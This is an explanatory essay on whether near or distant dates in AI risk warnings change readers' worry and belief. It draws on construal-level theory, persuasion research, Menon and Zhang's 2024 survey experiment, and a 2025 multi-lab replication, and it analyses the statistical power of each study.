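# How Near and Distant AI Timelines Affect Perceived Risk

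## What a near or distant date could do to a reader's sense of risk

Warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often name a date. The date comes from an AI timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. That level is often transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the economy and society on a very large scale. Forecasters disagree by decades about when it will arrive, so two honest writers can give the same warning with very different dates.

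Suppose one such warning reads, "Transformative AI will probably arrive by 2029. Nobody yet knows how to keep it under human control, and a failure could kill a large part of humanity." This version has a near framing. Changing only the date, to 2060, gives it a distant framing. A reader of the 2029 version might be more worried because the danger is close, or less worried because she does not believe the warning.

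### Isolating the effect of the date

Random assignment lets an experimenter test whether a date changes people's sense of risk. Comparing people who have already seen early dates with people who have seen late ones would not help much, because the two groups probably differ in other ways. Someone who follows AI news closely, for example, probably sees more early dates and probably also differs from other people in how worried she was to begin with. In an experiment, the experimenter randomly assigns each participant a version to read. The people who read one version form a treatment arm, while a control group reads nothing or a version without a date. With enough participants, random assignment spreads worriers, engineers and optimists about evenly across the groups, so if the groups' average answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the date is responsible. The 2024 experiment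 that told Americans AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060 relies on this reasoning.

"The date" here covers everything that readers infer from it. A man of seventy may conclude that 2060 is not his problem, while another reader may think it leaves plenty of time for a fix. Someone who reads the 2029 version may decide that the writer is a crank. Randomising the date measures the combined effect of these reactions but can't show how much each one contributes.

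The questions the experimenter asks afterwards also matter. Perceived risk is a person's judgment of how likely and how bad a harm is, worry is a feeling, and support for policies is a political opinion. A reader can think a catastrophe fairly likely without worrying about it, or worry about it and still oppose regulation. Plausibility, meaning how believable a reader finds the stated date, is another separate measure.

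Researchers compare results across different questionnaires using the effect size d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average). If worry is rated from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25, and the group given a near date averages 5 points more than the group given a distant one, then d = 5/25 = 0.2. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

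### Construal-level theory

Construal-level theory is the psychological theory that bears most directly on dates. A construal is a person's mental picture of something, and the theory's central claim is that people think about distant things more abstractly than about close ones. Trope and Liberman (2010), in *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance*, define distance as how far away something feels from the self, here and now. Something can be distant in time, in space, socially (a stranger is more distant than a friend) or in likelihood (a mere possibility is more distant than a fact).

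Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, illustrate the claim with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and the value of celebrating a couple's love. The day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony. (The same team's large replication put the effect of distance in time on abstraction at d = 0.08, where the original experiment had 0.92, so the theory needs careful handling.)

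*Temporal Construal* (Trope and Liberman, 2003) suggests that a date changes how people picture an event, even when the other information stays the same, because of an overgeneralized habit. People usually learn the practical details of an event only as it approaches, and they can usually put off thinking about them until then. They therefore get used to picturing distant events in general terms, and they keep doing so even when they have the same details about a near event and a distant one. The two versions of the AI warning give the same details with different dates. If the theory is right, the reader of the 2060 version pictures something like "humanity loses control of its machines", while the reader of the 2029 version pictures her own job, her own children and the chatbot on her phone.

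### Which way should worry move?

One answer, the urgency hypothesis, is that a near date raises worry by making the harm concrete and pressing. It has some support from research on time discounting, the tendency to give less weight to more distant outcomes. Trope and Liberman review this research and report that the weight falls steeply at first and then more gently, along a hyperbola. A standard formula for such a curve is 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay in years and k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 0.1, chosen only for illustration, and delays counted from 2026, a harm in 2029 keeps 77% of its weight and a harm in 2060 keeps 23%. Delaying the near harm by ten years, to 2039, lowers its weight by 33 percentage points, while the same delay lowers the distant harm's weight by only 4. So if discounting alone determined worry, near dates should worry people more, and it should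 matter a good deal which near date a writer picks but very little which distant one.

The urgency hypothesis also appears in climate communication. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* reports that scholars often recommend making climate change feel closer to spur action, but that there is little evidence this works on its own.

A distant catastrophe may still worry readers, because people don't discount all delayed outcomes equally. In the research that Trope and Liberman review, people discount losses of money less steeply than gains, and large rewards less steeply than small ones. Some researchers add that people can dread a bad event while they wait for it, which makes a delayed event worse. Human extinction would be an extremely large loss, and a reader who expects it in 2060 has decades to dread it. We don't know whether findings about modest sums of money apply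 to extinction, but they give no reason to assume that a distant date must calm readers.

Construal-level theory also does not settle whether a distant date makes readers more or less worried. On the 2003 account, people judge distant events more by the value they attach to the abstract description. "Cheating" sounds worse than "peeking at my neighbor's exam to compare answers", so the same act should seem worse when it lies far ahead. "Human extinction" may likewise seem worse than any concrete scene a reader can imagine for 2029, in which case the distant version should frighten her more. Or the concrete scene, with her own children in it, may seem worse. Researchers would have to learn which picture frightens readers more before they could use the theory to predict worry.

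Experimenters have also disagreed about the direction of effects on moral judgment, a neighbouring area. Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported in 2008 that people judge distant good and bad deeds more extremely than near ones. Gong and Medin ran four experiments for *Construal levels and moral judgment* (2012), prompting people to think concretely or abstractly, and found that concrete thinking led to more extreme judgments.

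The date may also affect whether readers believe in the risk. *More Expensive, More Attractive?* summarises research finding that people think more about how desirable something is when it is distant, and more about how feasible it is when it is near. For example, the food matters more to the appeal of a restaurant visit when the visit is far off, and the trouble of getting there matters more when it is close. These studies are about people's own plans, so applying them to world events is a stretch, but the analogy is natural. A reader given the year 2060 can dwell on how bad uncontrolled AI would be, while a reader given 2029 is more likely to ask how anyone would build it by then, with what chips and electricity, and what it would have to do that present systems do not.

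Such questions tend to weaken a forecast. Trope and Liberman argue that incidental details commonly undermine people's confidence in a prediction, so people may be at least as confident predicting the distant future as the near future, even though they know less about it. A near date brings the danger closer in time. But if a reader finds the date implausible, it could also make the danger seem less likely, and because likelihood is one of the theory's four distances, the danger may feel no closer overall.

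### When the reader does not believe the date

The disbelief hypothesis is that a near date can be so far from what a reader expects that she rejects it, and perhaps trusts the writer less afterwards. It draws on old persuasion research about discrepancy, the gap between what a message advocates and what its reader already believed.

*The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude Change* (Nemecek, 1985) describes two theories of how people respond to messages they disagree with. Dissonance theory holds that such messages cause discomfort. In conversation, a person can relieve the discomfort by arguing back or seeking allies, but a reader alone with an article can only change her mind or disparage the source. Social judgment theory reaches a similar conclusion through the idea of a latitude of acceptance, the range of positions around her own that a person is willing to entertain.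 Messages inside this range can persuade her, but messages well outside it do not.

Early experiments disagreed about whether messages further from people's own views change their opinions more. Hovland, Harvey and Sherif found in 1957 that moderately discrepant messages changed opinions most. Zimbardo found in 1960 that the most discrepant ones did, but his students believed that the opinion came from a close friend, who is hard to dismiss. Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith then varied the source's credibility in 1963 and found that the moderately credible source lost influence when its message became very discrepant, while the highly credible source did not.

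Bochner and Insko suspected that nobody had yet tried a message so extreme that even a credible source could not persuade people of it. Their 1966 experiment was about how many hours a person should sleep, a number that cannot go below zero. The recommendations ranged from eight hours a night to none, and came from a source of either high or moderate credibility. They predicted that, for both sources, opinions would change more as the advice moved further from ordinary beliefs, up to a point, and then change less.

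Later authors cite this classic case of a claim too extreme to persuade as evidence for an upside-down U-shaped curve, but Nemecek reports that the highly credible source produced a significant straight-line increase in opinion change and no significant curve. The source's influence dropped sharply at the most extreme recommendation, though apparently not by a statistically significant amount. The experiment therefore suggests, but does not establish, that even a trusted source may have a limit. Nemecek also concludes from the wider literature that moderately credible sources start to lose influence at smaller gaps between their claim and the audience's view than highly credible sources do. If that holds for AI, the same early date could persuade readers when it comes from one source and backfire when it comes from another.

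Nemecek also tested a rival explanation, that readers react mainly to surprise (the gap between the message and what they expected its source to say) rather than to discrepancy (the gap between the message and their own prior opinion). Changing the message alters both gaps, so he varied them separately in an experiment with 183 college students. He expected the effect of discrepancy to disappear, but it did not. In the earlier studies he reviewed, surprise also had an effect, usually making messages more persuasive. An early date might therefore carry more weight coming from someone known for late ones than from a habitual alarmist.

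*Psychological Discrepancy in Message-Induced Belief Change* (Huang, Fink and Cai, 2021) provides better evidence for the upside-down U. In the study, 448 American participants were given the case of an armed bank robber and a guideline of 10 years in prison. They were then told that a judge had sentenced the robber to 15, 30 or 50 years, depending on their group, and named the sentence they thought right. As the judge's sentence increased, the participants' sentences rose and then fell.

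The model that fitted these data best treats the reader's final position as a weighted average:

final position = (w₀s₀ + wΔs) / (w₀ + wΔ), with Δ = e^(−γψ)

s₀ is the reader's initial belief, s is the position the message advocates, and w₀ and w are their respective weights. The factor Δ shrinks the message's weight as ψ, the gap as she experiences it, grows, and γ sets how fast. An invented example shows how a larger gap can produce a smaller shift. Suppose a reader expects transformative AI in 2065 and gives equal weight to her own view and to the message, and Δ is e^(−0.08 × gap in years). A message with a date of 2055 moves her estimate by 3.1 years, one with 2045 moves it by 3.4 years, and one with 2030 moves it by only 2.0 years. Without the shrinking factor, the 2030 message would have moved it by 17.5 years.

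Two other results from Huang and colleagues bear on dates. The larger the gap, the lower participants rated the judge's decision on a combined scale that included the judge's credibility and trustworthiness, which fits the idea that an extreme claim lowers its source's standing. But participants mostly disregarded the extreme message rather than moving away from it. Only 15 of the 448 ended below where they had started, and the 50-year sentence produced no more of them than the 15-year one.

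The experiments on sleep advice and prison sentences concerned opinions about what ought to happen, while an AI timeline is a forecast that will turn out right or wrong. The experiments also measured how far people moved towards the advocated number, not how worried they became. A reader can dismiss 2029 as absurd, settle on 2050, and still be more frightened of AI than before.

### How the two effects can cancel

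Urgency and disbelief could both affect readers without showing up in the average, as these invented numbers illustrate. Readers start with a worry of 40 out of 100. Of those given the near date, 30% believe it, and their worry rises to 70. Of those given the distant date, 70% believe it, and their worry rises to 55. Readers who reject a date stay at 40, except in the last row, where those who reject the near date become less worried than before.

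| Version | Share who accept the date | Worry if they accept | Worry if they reject | Average worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near date | 30% | 70 | 40 | 49 |
| Distant date | 70% | 55 | 40 | 50.5 |
| Near date, with backlash | 30% | 70 | 35 | 45.5 |

The near average is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40 = 49, and the distant average is 0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 40 = 50.5. With a standard deviation of 25, the 1.5-point difference is a d of 0.06, which most experiments would report as no effect. Yet the near date raises worry by 30 points among those who believe it, compared with 15 for the distant date, and fewer than half as many people believe it. If worry among those who reject the near date drops to 35, the near average falls 5 points below the distant one, or d = 0.2. The prison-sentence experiment gives some reason to doubt that drop, since so few people in it moved the wrong way.

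The result depends heavily on how many readers accept the near date. With no backlash, 2029 and 2060 raise perceived risk equally when 35% of readers accept 2029, and above that share 2029 raises it more. The result would therefore reverse if readers found 2029 only slightly more believable, while among sceptics 2060 would clearly raise perceived risk more.

An experimenter who wants to know more than the average effect can ask everyone, before they read anything, when they expect transformative AI, and then compare the two versions among people who gave similar answers. This is safer than comparing the believers in one arm with the believers in the other, because the experimenter randomly assigns the dates but not belief in them, and the 30% who accept 2029 may have been more anxious about AI from the start. Visibly unequal spreads in the risk ratings would also suggest that the date had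 an effect, even if the two averages were nearly equal. In the example without backlash, the near date splits its readers into one cluster at 70 and another at 40, and that split alone has a standard deviation of about 14 points, compared with 7 for the distant date.

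## The 2024 experiment that told Americans AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060

Two political scientists, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, have run the most direct published test of how a predicted date affects readers. Menon works at the University of California, Merced (UC Merced), and Zhang at Syracuse University. For *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (*The Journal of Politics*, 2025), they warned American adults that AI could take people's jobs, and varied the year in the warning. They expected early years to make people demand retraining programmes or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, working or not). The warnings mostly had little effect, and only the most distant year, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss.

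Menon and Zhang suggest an explanation for the 2060 result that is close to the disbelief hypothesis. The result supports that hypothesis less strongly than it appears to, because of both the questions they asked and the size of their sample.

### The warning and the questions

In March 2024 Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace software engineers, legal clerks, teachers, nurses and workers in many other professions. The arrival year given for this "transformative AI", by which Menon and Zhang meant roughly human-level AI, was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third.

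The fourth group, the control, received no timeline information, according to UC Merced's news item on the study, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Its members may have read the same warning without a year, or no warning at all. If they read no warning, a difference between a dated group and the control group could come from the warning's mention of nurses and engineers losing their work rather than from the year. Comparing the dated groups with each other is a better test of the year's effect.

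Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were in those estimates. They also rated how worried they were about job loss and indicated their support for several policies, including a universal basic income, limits on automation, retraining, and more funding for AI research.

The estimates come closest to measuring perceived risk, though they leave out how bad people think the harm would be. None of the questions measures how plausible people find the predicted arrival date. Someone may be very confident that her job is safe until 2050 because she finds the 2026 prediction absurd, or because she has never thought much about it. Her confidence rating would be the same either way.

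### What the dates changed

In their abstract, Menon and Zhang report that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. The three groups that had read a dated warning, pooled together, were more concerned than the control group about unemployment caused by technology, but their policy preferences were no different.

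According to UC Merced, only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss, and participants who read that AI was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read a distant date. Participants' estimates of when automation would come hardly changed. The university says in one place that these estimates were not meaningfully altered and in another that they were "somewhat sooner".

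According to the news item, shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to automation, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract. Where the two conflict, the abstract is more reliable, because Menon and Zhang wrote it for a peer-reviewed journal, while the news item simplifies their work for a general audience. But both could be roughly true, given how small an effect the study could detect.

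### How small an effect the study could detect

Neither the abstract nor the news item gives effect sizes or confidence intervals, but the smallest statistically significant difference can be roughly estimated from the number of participants. Four equal groups would have had about 610 people each. For two groups of that size, the standard error of d (the typical chance error in the estimate) is about √(2/610) ≈ 0.057. At the usual 5% threshold, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or d ≈ 0.11.

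The true difference has to be larger than this for a study to detect it reliably, because sampling error will sometimes push the observed difference below the threshold. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true d must be about (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.057 ≈ 0.16. Pooling groups lowers both figures a little.

| Comparison | People | Observed d needed for significance | True d that the study would detect 80% of the time |
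|---|---|---|---|
| One dated group with the control group, or with another dated group | 610 and 610 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 2026 and 2030 groups together with the 2060 group | 1,220 and 610 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| All three dated groups together with the control group | 1,830 and 610 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The table assumes groups of equal size and a plain comparison of averages. Adjusting for participants' age, education or politics might make the study a little more sensitive, and weighting the sample to match the population would probably make it less sensitive.

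If people's worry ratings on a 0-to-100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, a d of 0.16 is 4 points. On a policy that half the public supports, it is about 8 percentage points. Menon and Zhang would probably have noticed if an early date had frightened people badly or had turned an even split on basic income into a clear majority. But they had only about a 42% chance of detecting a 5-point rise in support, which can matter a great deal in politics.

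In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that 27% of US workers in a Gallup poll worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier, which corresponds to a d of about 0.17. The smallest effect that Menon and Zhang could reliably detect from a single vignette was about as large as this change, which happened over a whole year in which workers saw news about AI and used it at work.

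Psychological theory gives no reason to expect a large effect either. In the replication by Calderon and colleagues, distance in time changed abstraction only slightly (d = 0.08). If the date in a vignette changed worry by the same amount, an experiment with 610 people per group would produce a significant difference about 29% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 2,450 people per group, as many as Menon and Zhang had in total.

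Experiments of that size are expensive, but researchers do run them. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment on AI and its economic effects with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. With a sample that large split into four equal groups, researchers could detect a d of about 0.07.

### Did the early dates make people slightly more anxious?

The pooled result suggests that the 2026 and 2030 groups were also more concerned than the control group, but by too little to be significant. For the three dated groups together to differ significantly from the control group, their concern had to be higher by an average d of about 0.09. If the 2026 and 2030 groups had been no more concerned than the control group, the 2060 group would have had to exceed it by about 0.28, which is a lot to expect from one short text. All three groups were probably somewhat more concerned,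 with only the 2060 group passing the 0.11 threshold for significance.

In that case, the news item's "slightly more anxious" would loosely describe how the 2026 and 2030 groups compared with the control group, and the abstract would be right that the early dates had no significant effect. The phrase "shorter timelines" would still be misleading, because it suggests that people were anxious because the date was early, when 2060 seems to have made them at least as anxious. This explanation assumes that the pooled result and the 2060 result come from the same question about worry, or from very similar ones. If not, the conflict remains.

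### Comparing 2060 with the control group and with 2026

ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reported that the 2060 forecast caused more worry about job loss than the 2026 forecast did. UC Merced describes a narrower result, in which the 2060 group was significantly more worried than the control group while the 2026 and 2030 groups were not. These comparisons with the control group do not show whether people who read the 2060 forecast worried more than people who read the 2026 one, which a writer choosing between a near and a distant date needs to know.

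A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose that, on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, the 2060 group is 3 points more worried than the control group (d = 0.12) and the 2026 group is 2 points more worried (d = 0.08). If the vignettes had no effect, chance would produce a gap of at least 3 points about 4% of the time and a gap of at least 2 points about 16% of the time, so only the 2060 result is significant. But the 2060 and 2026 groups differ by just 1 point, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly half the time, so there is hardly any evidence that the two dates affect people differently.

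This can easily happen with 610 people per group. Suppose all three vignettes truly raised worry by the same modest amount, d = 0.10. Each would then have about a 42% chance of a significant result, and exactly one of the three would reach significance in about a quarter of repeated runs of the study. The year that did so would vary by chance, but people might still be tempted to explain what was special about it.

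If no vignette had any effect, there would still be about a one in eight chance that at least one of the three groups differed significantly from the control group on a given question. Menon and Zhang asked several questions, which raises the chance of at least one such false positive. The significant pooled result suggests that reading a dated warning had some effect, but it gives no reason to think that the 2060 warning had a larger effect than the 2026 one.

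Neither Menon and Zhang's abstract nor the university's account reports that the 2060 group was significantly more worried than the 2026 group. Such a difference would have been the study's most surprising result, since it would mean that people worry less when told AI will arrive sooner, and Menon and Zhang would very likely have put it in the abstract. ScienceBlog may still be right that the 2060 group's average was a little higher in this sample, but that is poor evidence that 2060 would worry the American public more than 2026.

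### Was 2060 simply easier to believe?

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast raised worry because it seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. According to UC Merced, they acknowledge that their design did not test the credibility of expert forecasts. Their explanation is therefore a guess, and the difference between years that it is meant to explain may not exist.

This guess is reasonable. It fits the research on discrepancy, which finds that messages very far from people's own views tend to be less persuasive, but only if Americans in 2024 found arrival dates of 2026 and 2030 much harder to believe than 2060. The evidence on whether they did is mixed.

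*Public opinion on AI safety*, a summary of surveys by the nonprofit Sentience Institute, provides evidence against the credibility explanation. In 2023 the median American respondent expected AI to have "general intelligence" in two years and to reach human level in five, or around 2028. A vignette with 2030 should have been easy for that respondent to believe, since it put human-level AI only slightly later than expected, and 2060 should have seemed oddly late. If credibility explained the results, one might expect 2030 to have worked at least as well as 2060.

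Answers to other questions suggest that the public expects slower AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from spring 2026 of when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median member of the public said 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). People who in 2026 still thought AI was more than ten years from handling a day's programming would have found it hard to believe in 2024 that it could replace software engineers, teachers and nurses within two years.

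The two surveys may conflict less than they seem to. "Human-level AI" is vague enough that a fluent chatbot might almost qualify, but people can picture a nurse's work in detail and find it hard to imagine AI doing it. The vignettes named actual professions, so the later forecasts may better reflect what many readers found believable.

Experts could not have given participants a reliable date either. In the survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI researchers expected human-level performance 13 to 48 years sooner than a similar group had expected only fourteen months earlier, depending on how the question was worded. A participant who had followed the news in early 2024 could have found experts who supported almost any of the three years, and had some reason to distrust all three dates.

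The wording of the worry question may be a bigger problem for the credibility explanation. According to ScienceBlog, the question was about job loss within the next decade. Someone who read the 2060 vignette in March 2024 and believed it should have been reassured, because AI would be unlikely to take her job before 2034. If the vignette made people more worried about the next ten years, it was not because they believed the date and reasoned from it.

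Readers of the 2060 version may have taken that year as the latest possible date and assumed that some jobs, including theirs, would go much sooner. Or the vignette may have reminded them that machines can replace people like them, with the year making little difference. Credibility could still have mattered, because a plausible year might have helped readers take the rest of the text seriously, where an absurd one might have led them to dismiss it all. But in that case they found the general warning credible, and a version with no date might have worried them just as much.

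### Reading an early date and believing it

Participants' estimates of when automation would come hardly changed, so most people who read 2026 or 2030 evidently did not adopt those years. Menon and Zhang describe their findings as evidence that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn", which fits this reading. The experiment therefore shows how people responded to reading an early date, but not how worried they would have been if they had believed it.

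Menon and Zhang have good evidence that announcing a near date does not greatly increase support for policies against the risk, but much less evidence about what would happen if the risk did start to feel near. A person who reads "2026" and still expects automation in 2045 may not feel any closer to the risk. The results therefore fit less well with the wider conclusion in the abstract, which connects them to research (much of it on climate change) in which making a risk feel closer does not necessarily increase support for such policies.

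### Why policy preferences stayed put

Zhang had found something similar in three earlier experiments, which tested whether people would change their minds about immigration and trade after learning how many jobs automation might destroy. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), people kept their anti-immigration and anti-trade views even after seeing evidence that automation was by far the greater threat to jobs. They also did not become more likely to support retraining programmes.

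In a summary quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), Zhang reported that raising awareness of automation neither reduced opposition to globalization nor increased support for policies to prepare workers for disruption. Axios covered the work before it had been peer reviewed, and Zhang published it in conference proceedings in 2022 as "No Rage Against the Machines".

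The earlier experiments tested whether a warning about automation changes people's politics, and the 2024 experiment also tested whether the year in the warning matters. Policy preferences did not change in any of them, so the choice of years is probably not the main reason the 2024 experiment found no change.

Other researchers have found that the threat of automation does change some policy preferences. *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), a research column reposted by Naked Capitalism, describes experiments in which fear of automation led workers to demand higher taxes and more redistribution. Workers also planned to join a union to protect their jobs rather than learn new skills or change occupation.

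*Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) found that people concerned about technology supported slowing it down, but found little evidence that they wanted more compensation for workers who lose out. If that pattern held in the United States in 2024, worried participants should have favored limits on automation over a universal basic income.

Menon and Zhang also found no effect on support for limits on automation, but their vignettes had changed worry so little that they could hardly have detected one. If the vignettes raised concern by d = 0.10 and affected support only through concern, and each standard deviation of concern raised support by 0.3 standard deviations (a figure invented for illustration), support would rise by 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.03 standard deviations, far less than a study of 2,440 people could detect. The result therefore does not show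 that worried people have no interest in policy.

People may also worry about jobs in general without worrying about their own. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022), in *The End of Work is Near, Isn't It?*, surveyed people in Germany and the United States and found that a majority saw automation as a major threat to overall employment, while less than a third were concerned about their own job prospects. An office worker might accept that AI will put millions of people out of work by 2030 but not worry about losing her own job, and so see no need for a retraining scheme she doesn't expect to use.

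### How far the results carry over to other warnings

A date could have a different effect in a warning about human extinction than in Menon and Zhang's vignettes, because people can check a claim about jobs against their own working lives. A nurse who reads that AI could replace her within two years can dismiss the claim at once because she knows how much of her day she spends lifting, washing and calming patients. She has no comparable experience to help her judge a claim that AI could escape human control by the same year. That might make her more willing to accept the early date, or she might dismiss the whole claim as science fiction.

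Many machine learning researchers have firmer ideas than the general public about what current systems lack and when that might change. A researcher who expects slow progress would probably find an early date less plausible than most people do, while one who expects fast progress might find it obvious. Menon and Zhang's averages for the American public can't show how either would react.

Participants also read only one vignette, once, and the survey could not track how their views changed afterwards. Outside an experiment, people meet the same forecasts repeatedly, from friends, employers and newspapers. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reports for the Pew Research Center that 71% of US adults in June 2026 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Beliefs that barely change after one short text can evidently shift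 over two years, so "stubborn" describes people's reaction to a vignette better than it describes public opinion over time.

The earliest of the three years, 2026, has arrived. Whether transformative AI has too depends on the definition, but AI has not replaced the country's nurses and teachers, so participants who dismissed the 2026 vignette were right about those jobs. A weak response to an early date may therefore reflect sound judgment rather than a failure of communication, since some early dates are wrong.

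Anyone repeating the experiment would need new years, perhaps 2028, 2032 and 2062, and would be surveying a different public. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, describes an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 US adults, who on the whole expected AI to grow the economy but not the number of jobs. People who already expect this may find a near date easier to believe than participants did in 2024. They may also already be so worried that a near date could fully convince them and still barely change their answers.

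## The 2025 replication of construal-level theory's claim about temporal distance

According to construal-level theory, people think about distant events more abstractly, so readers would picture an AI catastrophe in 2060 more vaguely than one in 2029. An influential early experiment on this effect had 32 participants. When researchers in 78 laboratories repeated it with nearly 3,000 participants, they found an effect less than a tenth of the original size.

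### Locking a door tomorrow or next year

Liberman and Trope ran the original experiment in 1998. They asked one group to imagine doing everyday activities tomorrow and another to imagine doing them the next year. Participants then chose between two descriptions of each activity. For example, "locking a door" could be "putting a key in the lock", which is a step in the action, or "securing the house", which is its purpose. The theory treats the purpose as more abstract because a person can secure a house in many ways that involve no key.

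The items come from the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire of 25 activities that Vallacher and Wegner published in 1989. Liberman and Trope used 19 of them, leaving out some that did not suit their participants, such as joining the army. Each participant's score was the number of purposes they chose. People who imagined the next year scored higher, with an effect size of d = 0.92.

That is a large effect, but a sample of 32 people is too small to measure it precisely. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from 0.18 to 1.66. The experiment gave some reason to think that distance in time makes people think more abstractly, but very little information about how much.

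### A large literature of small studies

Many researchers built on the result. In *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction*, Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015) pooled 267 experiments from 106 papers. They reported medium-sized effects of distance on abstraction and on "downstream consequences", the judgments, predictions and behaviour that are supposed to follow from thinking abstractly. Worry about AI would be a downstream consequence. In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood give the pooled estimate for temporal distance and abstraction as about d = 0.50, which they think was probably too high.

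They have good reason to think so. Half of the experiments on distance and abstraction had 70 participants or fewer. With 70 people in two equal groups, a difference is statistically significant only if the observed d is at least about 0.48. If the true effect is 0.08, every significant result in the predicted direction from a study of that size exaggerates it at least about sixfold. If editors prefer significant results, journals will publish mostly exaggerated estimates, and pooling the published studies won't remove the exaggeration.

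Sánchez and colleagues compiled a list of earlier results with the Behavior Identification Form, in which every effect above 0.5 came from a study of 68 people or fewer. The largest study, an unpublished 2009 test by Bar-Anan with 897 participants, found a significant effect of −0.18, meaning participants chose fewer purposes when they thought about the more distant time.

Maier and colleagues reanalysed Soderberg's data in 2024 with a statistical method that corrects for publication bias. Calderon and colleagues report that the corrected effect of distance on abstraction was close to zero, and that the literature contained far more positive results than the studies' sample sizes should produce.

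*Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, from Replication Index, a blog on the reliability of psychological research, argues that the method can pull a real effect towards zero, because it starts from assumptions that favour small effects and then averages in a model with no effect. The blog is also critical of construal-level theory. Its *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) predicted that the coming multi-lab project would find an effect below d = 0.2. Both sides of the argument over the method were trying to work out what unpublished studies would have shown, and a large new experiment was a better way to find out.

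### The experiment with 78 laboratories

Calderon, Mac Giolla, Ask, Luke and many collaborators ran that experiment as a registered report, a format in which reviewers approve the plan before anyone collects data, so a disappointing result can't prevent publication. The journal accepted the finished report in October 2025 and printed it the following spring. The laboratories, in 27 countries and regions, recruited 11,775 participants and randomly assigned each to one of four experiments, one for each kind of psychological distance. The experiment on time had 2,941 participants, who used a computer this time and imagined the same 19 activities taking place either tomorrow or next year.

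The group that imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 purposes out of 19, and the group that imagined tomorrow chose 9.09. The difference is about a third of one answer, or d = 0.08, with a 95% interval from 0.003 to 0.16.

The effect size d can be converted into the chance that a random person from the distant group has a more abstract score than a random person from the near group. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spreads, that chance is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is about 74% for the original effect of 0.92 and about 52% for the replication's 0.08, close to the 50% expected if there were no effect.

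The effect may not exist. In the experiment on time, about a fifth of the participants later failed a question about when they had been asked to imagine the activities. Leaving them out kept the estimate at 0.08 but widened the interval to include zero. When people imagined next year, they chose the purpose significantly more often for five of the 19 activities and significantly less often for another five. Still, a large effect with this procedure is unlikely, because the upper end of the interval is only 0.17.

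Calderon and colleagues had checked whether the form could detect abstract thinking and whether next year felt distant. In earlier tests, they told people directly to think about events in abstract or concrete terms, and scores on the form differed by d = 1.42. They relied on this form because four other measures of abstraction failed the same test. They also asked people how distant "tomorrow" and "next year" felt, and the answers differed by d = 0.98.

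The results varied between laboratories no more than expected by chance. This counts against the effect being strong in some places and absent in others, an explanation that defenders of a psychological theory often suggest after a disappointing replication.

### Place, likelihood and other people

The experiments on the other three distances gave the theory even less support. Imagining a new apartment near a distant city rather than near home changed abstraction by d = 0.04. When participants imagined helping a friend move for a job, abstraction differed by d = 0.03 depending on whether the friend had a 5% or a 95% chance of getting the job. Neither effect was distinguishable from zero.

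The theory predicts that readers will think more abstractly about the danger in an AI warning if an implausible date makes that danger seem less likely. The experiment found no sign of such a shift, but it concerned helping a friend move, so the result may not apply to warnings about human extinction.

In the experiment on social distance, participants imagined either someone of similar age, sex and interests or someone very different. They chose fewer abstract descriptions for the person unlike themselves, the opposite of the theory's prediction (d = −0.27). The questionnaire produced this result because abstract descriptions, which give an action's purpose, generally sound nicer than descriptions of its steps, and participants chose nicer descriptions for the person who resembled them. Once Calderon and colleagues adjusted for how pleasant each description sounded, the effect shrank to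 0.006.

The same adjustment raised the effect of time from 0.08 to 0.12, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.19. So the theory's claim about time probably holds a little more strongly than the headline figure indicates, but the effect is still small.

### How defenders of the theory replied

Defenders of the theory replied in a commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, which argues that there is good reason to expect the effect because abstract ideas change less over distance. Soderberg and colleagues give the example that asking someone to play a CD only makes sense where people have CDs, while asking for some music makes sense almost anywhere. Thinking abstractly about remote situations is therefore useful, but this gives little indication of how strongly people do so when a questionnaire mentions next year.

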